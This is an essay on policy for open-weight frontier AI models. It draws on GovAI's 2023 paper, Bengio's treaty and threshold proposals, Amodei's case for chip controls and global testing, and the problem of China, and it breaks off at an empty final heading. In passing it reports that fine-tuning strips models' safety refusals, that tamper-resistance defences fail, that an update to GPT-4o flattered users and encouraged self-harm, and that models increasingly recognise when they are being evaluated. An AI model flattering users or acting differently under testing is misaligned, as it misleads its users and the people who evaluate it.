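# Coordinated limits on open-weight frontier AI models: the arguments of GovAI, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, and the question of China

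## Open weights and GovAI's 2023 case for withholding some of them

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service.

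Whether to publish model weights became one of the main disputes in AI policy in 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 for download while OpenAI and Anthropic withheld the weights of GPT-4 and Claude 2. Supporters value open weights for research, competition and the independence they give users. Critics accept much of this, but argue that some future models will be too dangerous to release, because nobody can recall a published model. Some critics add that limits will only work if the main AI powers share them, since weights cross borders as easily as any other file.

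Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and co-authors from elsewhere set out the reasons for withholding some models in a 2023 paper. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for an international agreement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, first called for controls on chips and later for worldwide testing. Their proposals differ, but all of them face the question of China. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

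### What publication allows

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a GovAI paper by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), calls a model "open-source" if at least its architecture (the code that specifies its structure) and trained weights are public and free of charge. The paper leaves licences aside because a licence will not stop a person who plans serious harm.

Training is the expensive part of making a model. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents to run. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model and pays only to run it. They can run it on private or rented machines, study its internals, pass on copies, and fine-tune it (train it further to change its behavior), all without the developer seeing.

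Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights and lets others use the model on conditions that it sets and can monitor. This is usually done through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's computers. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a gradient from closed to open release. Google DeepMind's Flamingo was at the closed end, since nobody outside the company could use it. Customers could send requests to GPT-4, and could also fine-tune GPT-3.5, without holding the weights of either. Llama 2 came with public weights. GPT-NeoX was at the open end, since the research group EleutherAI published its weights, data and code without restrictions on use. A developer can make a model more open at any time, but it cannot take back weights it has already released.

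### The argument for withholding some models

Seger and colleagues write about "highly capable" models, which perform a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as people do or better. They avoid the term "frontier model", meaning a model at or near the highest general capability reached so far, because the frontier moves and a model some way behind it may still be dangerous. They are concerned with extreme risks, such as significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. One measure they cite is tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model might contribute by helping non-experts obtain biological weapons, or by strengthening attacks on electricity grids and other infrastructure. The evidence in 2023 was preliminary. Anthropic had tested its own model with biosecurity experts and reported that the effects were probably small at the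 time but could become real within two to three years.

Developers try to prevent such uses with safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Publishing the weights weakens these safeguards. A content filter is often separate software, and a user who runs the model privately can leave it out. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them. Fine-tuning can also add dangerous abilities, although this takes suitable data, computing power and skill. A developer can inspect the data customers use to fine-tune a model through its API, but not the data people use to fine-tune downloaded weights. The results of safety tests on a closed model therefore may not hold once its weights are published. Publication can also affect other developers' products, since researchers have used open-weight models to develop attacks that then worked against closed ones.

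Flaws are also harder to fix once a model is published. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Ordinary software has this problem too, since many users ignore updates, but Seger and colleagues think it is worse with AI. An ordinary patch usually improves a program for its user, whereas a safety patch often removes an ability, so people who want that ability have a reason to keep the old copy.

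Advocates of open software reply that publication helps defenders more than attackers, and for ordinary software Seger and colleagues largely agree. They use Shevlane and Dafoe's framework for judging when publishing knowledge aids misuse. Publication favours defence when attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, when many people can work on a remedy, and when the remedy is effective and spreads quickly. Software flaws tend to meet these conditions because attackers can find them unaided, programmers can usually fix them completely, and automatic updates distribute the fix. Large AI models fit less well. Researchers often cannot locate the source of a failure inside the model, repairs tend to be partial, and some kinds of misuse call for changes in institutions as well as in code. Seger and colleagues conclude that publishing AI models helps attackers more, relative to defenders,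 than publishing software does, though publishing a particular model may still help defenders more than attackers. They call this conclusion tentative because the balance will vary with each model and each use.

### What cannot be undone

The permanence this argument relies on is limited to copies that people already have. A developer can stop offering a model for download, and hosting sites can remove their copies. But *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developer cannot revoke the copies people already hold or prevent them from sharing those copies further.

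Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way, because that model has open weights and is downloaded more than three million times a month. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. A government order could not have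 disabled open weights already on thousands of private machines.

Closed models keep this advantage only while the weights stay secret. Meta at first gave the weights of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, only to selected researchers, but they leaked online about a week later. Still, a developer who withholds weights can change course later, which is impossible after publishing them. This is why Seger and colleagues say that some models should not be opened, "at least not initially."

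### Benefits, substitutes and recommendations

GovAI's 2023 paper accepts that open weights have brought large net benefits in most cases so far. It examines three of these benefits and proposes other ways to obtain part of each.

| Benefit | How far open weights provide it | Proposed substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Outsiders can find complex safety problems, including some that appear only after fine-tuning | Access for independent auditors and testers; release in stages; rewards for reporting failures |
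| Faster progress | Most help for new applications; some for safety research; less for raw capability, where computing power, data and talent are scarce | Plug-ins; APIs designed for researchers; downloads for vetted partners; large prizes for safety advances |
| Dispersed control | More people can adapt models and profit from them; little effect on who makes decisions about AI | Citizens' assemblies; publicly chosen oversight boards; regulation by democratic governments |

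The authors name several gaps in these substitutes. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, needs full or nearly full access to the weights. In a trial, OpenAI rewarded people for reporting safety failures in ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but few reported anything its own testers had missed. Companies may also favour researchers who suit their commercial interests, so the authors suggest that an independent body decide who gets access and how much.

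They finish with five recommendations:

1. Developers and governments should accept that publishing certain highly capable models would be too dangerous, at least at first.
2. Developers should assess the risks rigorously before publication, including what others could make of the model by fine-tuning it.
3. Developers should consider alternatives that offer some of the same benefits at lower risk.
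4. Developers, standard-setting bodies and open-source communities should work out detailed standards for the release of each model component.
5. Governments should oversee open-weight models and enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough, for example through liability law, licences or fines.

This proposal is milder than a ban. Seger and colleagues judged that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the critical level for the most extreme risks, and they said explicitly that they were not claiming any existing model was too dangerous to publish. They advised developers to assume, as a precaution, that the next generation might be, but did not predict that it would be. A model withheld today could become safe to publish once society has better defences or safeguards improve.

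The judgement about current models is now dated. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* says that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major terrorist attack with AI help, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as a credible concern. That is evidence of what the people who test models worry about, but it does not establish how much of the danger would come from open weights.

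### Does a release add any harm?

Bommasani and colleagues' main objection, in December 2023, was that a release that cannot be undone does no harm if the model gives people nothing they can't already get from a search engine. They asked for evidence of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and other tools, and found little. Some studies had shown that open-weight models could supply dangerous biological information, but Wikipedia and the US National Academies supplied the same information, and an attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it. Disinformation was harder to spread than to write.

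Kapoor and colleagues turned the objection into a six-step procedure. An analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. They applied the procedure to seven studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks. They stressed that the incomplete studies were not necessarily wrong, but could not show an increased risk on their own. The procedure can also count against open weights. Using it, they found a low marginal risk for the automated search for software flaws, but a considerable one for sexual images of people made without their consent, where open-weight image models had already done documented harm.

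The GovAI recommendations largely survive this objection, because they too make release depend on an assessment of risks and benefits. The two camps soon acknowledged this common ground. In July 2024 Seger signed a joint statement, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), with Peter Henderson and Aviya Skowron, who had co-written the marginal-risk paper. The signatories agreed that there was no compelling evidence that any major company had released the weights of a model it clearly should have withheld, but that some future models would call for "precautionary friction", such as staged release or structured access before the weights are published. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) likewise rejects a simple choice between open and closed, while repeating that developers cannot take back released weights.

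People still disagree about what the default should be when there is little evidence. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover unforeseen risks and offers no way to weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits. Permanence matters here because the developer of a closed model can learn from its mistakes and withdraw the model, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to find the serious mistakes before release. Waiting for proof of added harm is a reasonable rule for reversible decisions, but it is much riskier when a release cannot be undone.

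Findings of low marginal risk also go out of date. The finding on software flaws rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Casper and colleagues note that developers of closed models have since reported approaching critical risk thresholds, and that open-weight models are following behind. An analyst would have to repeat the six steps for 2026 models, and might well reach a different answer.

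### Who holds the power if weights stay closed?

A developer that keeps its weights private decides alone what the model may be used for. Bommasani and colleagues warn that this gives a few companies power over the products that others build, and can leave many services dependent on one model and sharing its faults. They add that rules such as liability for later misuse burden open developers most, because they tend to have less money and cannot control what users do. Seger and colleagues concede that companies might use safety concerns as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage.

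GovAI argues that open weights disperse less power than people suppose. It distinguishes between the powers to develop, use, profit from and govern AI. Publishing weights does most to spread the power to develop AI and least to spread the power to govern it. Even then, few organisations can afford to train a leading model, which in 2023 cost $10 million to $100 million in computing alone. The original developer also gains, because it can build outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its models. Kapoor and colleagues similarly accept that open weights are unlikely to make the chip market less concentrated.

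This weakens the objection but does not remove it. The substitutes for dispersed control depend on companies agreeing to share decisions, or on governments making them do so, and these are the parties whose power is in question. A person who holds the weights needs nobody's continued permission to use the model. In June 2026, customers around the world lost two models overnight because of an order from one government. This ability to withdraw a model is the main attraction of closed weights for a safety regulator, but it also gives a hospital or company in another country a good reason to prefer a model it can keep.

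### Can safeguards be made to last?

Both disputes would matter less if a developer could publish a model with safeguards that users could not remove. Safeguards that developers add after the main training have performed poorly so far. Casper and colleagues found that designers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models, including some with special defences. Under at least one form of tampering, every model lost much of its resistance to harmful requests while keeping most of its abilities.

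A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the University of Oxford, EleutherAI and UK AISI removed such material from the training data. Stephen Casper, a co-author, said in Oxford's announcement (2025) that the resulting model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts at further training. UK AISI reports that filtering can resist hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance.

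Filtering also has limits. The method in the Oxford study used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it removed many harmless documents. The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when a user supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer. OpenAI's researchers tried a version of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues, who review these results, think filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate abilities as closely related as attacking and defending computer systems. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but did not necessarily withstand fine-tuning.

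Durable safeguards may therefore make some releases safer, especially when the danger comes from specialised knowledge that most users never need. But they are not yet reliable enough for a developer to publish a model regardless of its abilities. Developers are also not making full use of the tests that already exist. In 2023, Seger and colleagues asked developers to examine how others might modify a model before they published it, but Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests of hostile fine-tuning before release.

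### The missing international agreement

The GovAI recommendations address developers, standard-setting bodies and governments, and propose no treaty or other agreement between states on publishing weights. The paper's closest suggestion to such an agreement, made outside the recommendations, is joint international research on AI safety along the lines of the particle physics laboratory CERN, with careful limits on membership and strict information security.

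This is a serious gap because a release's marginal risk, the harm it adds, depends on what others have already released. If a developer in one country withholds a model and a developer in another publishes one just as capable, the first gives up the benefits of publication and prevents little of the harm. National rules could still slow the spread of a dangerous ability, but only while the country's developers are ahead.

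In 2024, Bateman and colleagues raised the international question only as a topic for further research. The possibilities they sketched ranged from modest sharing of scientific assessments to a regime resembling the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Between these, they thought the major powers could conceivably agree on a few strict rules to guard against the loss of human control over AI. They expected the path to any such agreement to be narrow and long, and named tension between the United States and China as the most obvious obstacle.

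## Bengio's call for an international agreement, and how release thresholds would work

Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI safety needed a worldwide treaty and a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites (Bengio 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). He argued that the internet, computer viruses and biological viruses have no strong borders. Bateman and colleagues listed an agreement between states as a research topic a year later.

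In his testimony, Bengio named four things that governments can influence: who has access to powerful AI, whether it acts as intended, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. Publishing weights mainly affects access. Bengio pointed out that very few people may fly passenger jets, and proposed a similar rule for advanced models. Once a model passed "a critical threshold of competency", which he did not define, only licensed people and organisations could access its code and weights. Developers would also have to register any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The treaty would align these rules, national regulators would enforce them, and trade barriers would pressure reluctant countries to comply.

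Such a licence is hard to reconcile with open weights, since a developer cannot check everyone who ends up with a copy. That December, Bengio (2023) told a Senate forum in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that a regulator, not a company's chief executive, should decide whether a powerful frontier model could be open. The developer would have to prove the model safe, as a drug company does with a new medicine.

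He gave two reasons for caution. The first was misuse, since researchers had removed the safeguards of Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. The second was that governments know where uranium is, but would not know where a published model was or what people were doing with it. Each release of a frontier model weakens any treaty that relies on monitoring chips and data centres, because someone who starts from a published model needs far less computing to build something dangerous than someone who starts from nothing.

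### When openness stops being worth the risk

In a July 2024 blog post, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio accepted that publishing model weights was plausibly still doing more good than harm to safety, because academic researchers needed them and the models of the time did not seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. On this view, the risks of publishing a model outweigh the benefits once it is that powerful. He compared publishing such a model to publishing the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and thought elected governments should decide where that threshold lies.

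Defenders of open weights often argue that if everyone had a powerful AI, the good ones would outnumber the bad. Bengio replied in the same post that numbers may not help when attack is easier than defence. An attacker can prepare a pathogen in secret and release it all at once, while the defenders still have to find a cure. He added that an owner's good intentions do not guarantee that the AI will behave well. His point about attack and defence is strong for biological weapons but weaker for threats that defenders can counter quickly, so it supports limits on particular abilities better than limits on openness in general.

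In a talk the following year, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) said that open weights speed up safety research, including his own group's, and help to share power. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists the concentration of power among strong actors as a catastrophic risk, alongside destruction by weak actors and the loss of control over AI. Open weights may reduce the first risk while increasing the other two.

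He proposes sharing power over AI without releasing the weights. In 2023 he suggested requiring many of the licensed organisations to serve the public good, and setting up several publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in different democracies. In 2024 he added that AI companies could have to accept outsiders on their boards, and that trusted researchers could inspect a model's code under controls that stop them taking it away. Like GovAI's substitutes, these measures would need governments willing to impose them.

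### Bengio's 2026 statements and the report he chairs

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review with contributions from about 100 experts. The 2026 edition finds that open-weight models bring real benefits to research and business, especially for people with few resources. It largely agrees with GovAI's 2023 paper on the risks, and notes that misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview Transformer published at the launch.

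In that interview, Bengio said an international agreement would be rational for the countries involved because each wants the others to follow rules, as with nuclear weapons. He was speaking as a researcher, not as the report's chair. He did not expect the AI summit in India that February to produce a treaty.

Bengio made his next major statement after Anthropic decided in April to give Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations. In an interview with Fortune (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*), he objected that private individuals were "deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else" and asked about the companies and countries left without access. He wanted an oversight agency similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, and clearer duties on developers to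 avoid harming other countries' infrastructure.

In Nolan's paraphrase, Bengio said that any meaningful global response would need an agreement with China. He put the leading Chinese models roughly six months behind the American ones and said this gap did little to reduce the risk. He also said that open models could ultimately be even more dangerous than Mythos, because users can remove the safeguards. That warning concerns future open models and does not mean that those of April 2026 were already more dangerous. If his estimate of the gap was right, a restricted release gives defenders about half a year before a comparable open-weight model might appear.

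### How a release threshold works

Bengio's proposals require a way to tell which models are too dangerous to publish. A release threshold is a level of training compute or tested capability above which a developer must do extra testing or get permission before publishing a model's weights, or is barred from publishing them.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's chips perform while training a model. It is easy to estimate in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform up to about 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand of them working at 40% of that speed would take about a month to reach 10^25 operations. A regulator can therefore know before a model is trained that it will cross the threshold, though compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be.

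Capability tests examine the danger more directly. Testers might check whether a model can break into a well-defended network or help a novice make a pathogen. These tests take skill and time, and they require a model that already exists. They are also becoming less dependable. Transformer notes the safety report's warning that models increasingly recognise when someone is studying them.

Testers of open-weight models also have to examine modified versions, as GovAI's paper recommended. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* counts thousands of versions of advanced models on the hosting site Hugging Face whose makers have deliberately removed every safeguard. A useful test would therefore remove the refusals, fine-tune the model on dangerous material, and measure the result. The rule would have to state how much money, data and skill testers should assume an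 attacker has, because a model that is safe against a hobbyist may not be safe against a state.

At present, the developer usually judges the results. Bengio wants a public authority to decide, but he told The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, that regulators lack the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models. He recommended compulsory assessment by independent auditors or insurers. The two positions are compatible if auditors measure the risk and the authority decides how much of it to accept. If a model passes, the developer could release its weights. If it fails, the authority could require better safeguards, limit access to vetted users, or refuse the release.

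### What a compute threshold misses

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations to train today, and the threshold is 10^25. A year later, a developer could match it with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. After three years, 10^24 would be enough, a tenth of the threshold. To keep covering models with that ability, the regulator would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year.

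Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar advance would cut the compute needed for the model in this example from 2.7 × 10^25 operations to less than 4 × 10^24 at once.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another gap in a compute threshold. For example, a model with 100 billion weights might take 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Its developer could then train it further on 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) written by a stronger model that took 5 × 10^25. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the extra run would add 6 × 10^21 operations, or 0.2%. The total would still be less than a third of the threshold, even though the model would have gained some of the abilities of a model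 trained above it. How much it gains depends on the task and the data, and can only be measured by testing its capabilities.

Compute is therefore better suited to deciding which models to examine than which to release. Bengio used it this way in December 2023, when he described a compute threshold as a stand-in for danger and said regulators would have to adapt the threshold as training became more efficient.

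### Three designs

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the three designs that is law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers who release a model below this threshold under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties. Developers of models above it may still publish the weights, but they do not get the exemption. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, though this would do little about copies already downloaded.

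The EU's rules for modified versions also rest on compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing safeguards takes far less. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages safeguards, documentation and warnings to later users before release.

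*Beyond the Binary* proposes making openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could apply to download it, much as they do for genetic data from the UK Biobank. Others could run experiments on it in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without obtaining the weights. A model that nobody could release safely would stay closed. The paper calls for government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests, and sets no numbers itself.

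They give an example of what happens without shared thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks after an update that May, and anyone could download it. General benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so the comparison does not show that R1 was equally dangerous, and no common test existed that could have shown whether it was.

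Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, want to prevent superintelligence, AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, until it can be made safe. Their proposed agreement would bind states, led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips, then sanctions, and possibly stronger action if they worked towards superintelligence.

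| | EU AI Act | Tiered release | US–China-led agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based | Nobody | States that join |
| What triggers action | Training above 10^25 operations, or a decision by the Commission | Test results above a safety threshold, not yet set | Training above 10^22 operations (approval) or 10^24 (ban) |
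| Effect on open weights | Extra duties, but publication remains legal | Vetted access, or no release | No new models above the ban to publish |

The designs would treat the same model differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, half the EU's threshold, so the Act does not presume that it poses a systemic risk. Under tiered release, how openly OpenAI could share it would depend on the test results. Under the agreement, nobody could train a new model on that scale.

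The agreement therefore acts mainly before dangerous weights exist. According to the proposal, once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train it, which is more intrusive. For existing models, the agreement would ban further training above 10^23 operations. This would limit attempts to make today's open-weight models much more capable, but fine-tuning that costs a few hundred dollars falls far below even the level that needs approval. In 2024, Bengio hoped that special chips that run only approved code could make a treaty verifiable, but he warned that they would not be enough if the weights were not secure, because people can use and fine-tune a model without the latest chips.

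### Outdated thresholds and harmless models

Critics say compute thresholds soon go out of date and burden developers of large models that pose little danger. The EU's lawmakers anticipated both problems. The Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk, while a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission's powers help with an efficient or distilled model only if officials learn of it before its weights are public.

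Özcan and colleagues largely avoid the problem by relying on evidence of risk, so low-risk models stay open whatever their size. This creates more work for testers, who must keep their methods up to date and agree on what counts as dangerous. Bengio's rule that a model is considered unsafe until its developer proves otherwise would move much of that work to the companies. He would apply it only to very powerful systems, but it could still be a heavy burden for a small developer whose system is harmless.

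Scher and colleagues propose a much more drastic answer. They would let the parties revise the thresholds, but would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Without those restrictions, the size of the chip clusters that inspectors need to watch would fall by two-thirds each year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. They would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars, and accept that the world would forgo some useful AI. They acknowledged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

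## Amodei's position, from chip controls to worldwide testing

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model about as good as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it reported had cost only about $6 million to train. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and the releases raised doubts about US export controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts how the Biden administration had used these controls since late 2022 to cut Chinese firms off from the most advanced AI chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the controls now mattered even more. His essay defends limits on chips but does not discuss limits on open weights, although DeepSeek had published the weights of both models.

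### Why cheaper training did not weaken the case for controls

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the regular improvement in a model's performance as developers use more computing to train it. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. If a new method halves the cost, a developer can reach 40% for $5 million. Companies usually still spend the same amount and train a better model, because greater ability is worth so much to them. Amodei expected US developers to make similar savings soon and to apply them to far more chips.

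He also thought V3 was less surprising than it seemed. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much. V3 was weaker than Sonnet. Amodei described it as close to US models 7–10 months older, and estimated that a model that weak should cost half as much to train as one equal to Sonnet. With the fourfold reduction, V3 would have been on trend at an eighth of Sonnet's cost.

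Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Eight times DeepSeek's $6 million is $48 million, so V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted unless Sonnet cost more than that. Amodei did not give Sonnet's exact cost, and the fourfold rate and the factor of two are his own estimates, but the conclusion does not depend heavily on them. If costs fell threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, V3 would be expected to cost about a fifth to a sixth as much as Sonnet, and it would still be on trend if Sonnet cost around $30 million.

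Amodei expected that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several US companies would have enough chips to build it. If China did too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might take the lead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If China did not have enough chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and the United States and its allies might extend their lead by using AI to build better AI. Amodei believed that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000, worth about $1 billion, and some were probably smuggled, but he argued that purchases of $100 billion would be much harder to hide. He wanted the controls to prevent China from gaining military dominance, and said it should still share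 in AI's benefits for science and medicine.

Unlike the treaty Bengio wants, chip controls don't require China's consent, because the United States and its allies can refuse to sell the chips. The controls limit what a Chinese developer can train but don't directly restrict publication. The developer can still publish whatever it manages to train, and it can download American open weights without owning the chips that produced them. Running a downloaded model for millions of users would also take many chips, however, so the controls would still have some effect.

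### The forecast and China's computing capacity in 2026

China's own chip production is still very small next to America's. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures leave out the American chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or use remotely in other countries. Chinese executives confirm that the shortage hurts their companies. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips.

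Yet the chip shortage has not produced a clearly unipolar world. Anthropic put the best US models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* offers one explanation, arguing that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory. It estimates that China could match training runs that use about 100,000 chips, and possibly 300,000 to 500,000. If current trends continue, a single frontier model would need millions only by 2030. The shortage may therefore constrain China later than Amodei expected.

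Amodei's own predicted date has also moved slightly. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI of this kind was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two, which would mean mid-2027 to mid-2028.

### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones at a much lower cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered acting against open-weight models, including by imposing sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the weekend, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and David Sacks, a White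 House adviser on AI, accused it of using safety to defend its business.

Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. US officials were reportedly considering barring American businesses from using Chinese models. Amodei thought this would do little for security, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

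Amodei's main concern is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether models are published, and the worst case might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army. His secondary concerns are that people will use AI for cyber or biological attacks and that models themselves will behave dangerously. He agrees with GovAI that open weights may make these secondary dangers worse, which is the problem GovAI's whole paper addresses.

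The Anthropic statement makes three requests:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling and other ways round the controls.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release.

Amodei wants tests to determine whether open weights add to the danger. He disputes the industry letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if governments moved as fast as they did on COVID-19 vaccines. Bengio made much the same point in 2024.

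Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, "which means even the CCP would need to be on board". He thinks this may be possible because China, too, has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. That is a good reason to expect some agreement on biology, since a pandemic would cross borders, but a weaker reason to expect one on cyberattacks, which a government may want to be able to carry out itself. Amodei does not specify in the statement who would test Chinese models or what would happen if one failed.

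### Distillation

Amodei argues that distillation weakens chip controls because it takes much less computing than training an equally good model from scratch. In the Anthropic statement, he estimates that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, though not past them. Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for developers to set up channels for reporting distillation to a government agency.

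Distillation is fairly common across the industry, as ChinaTechNews.com's *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) points out, but the US government calls the large Chinese operations "adversarial" and has threatened sanctions. China's commerce ministry says the accusation has no basis in fact or law. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, regards distillation as a commercial problem that Amodei presents as a threat to national security.

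A cheap copy can both take customers from Anthropic and narrow the American lead. Distillation also means that limits on open weights cannot fully contain a model's abilities. A developer elsewhere can buy access to a closed model, train its own model on the answers, and publish the result.

### How testing could stop a release without a ban

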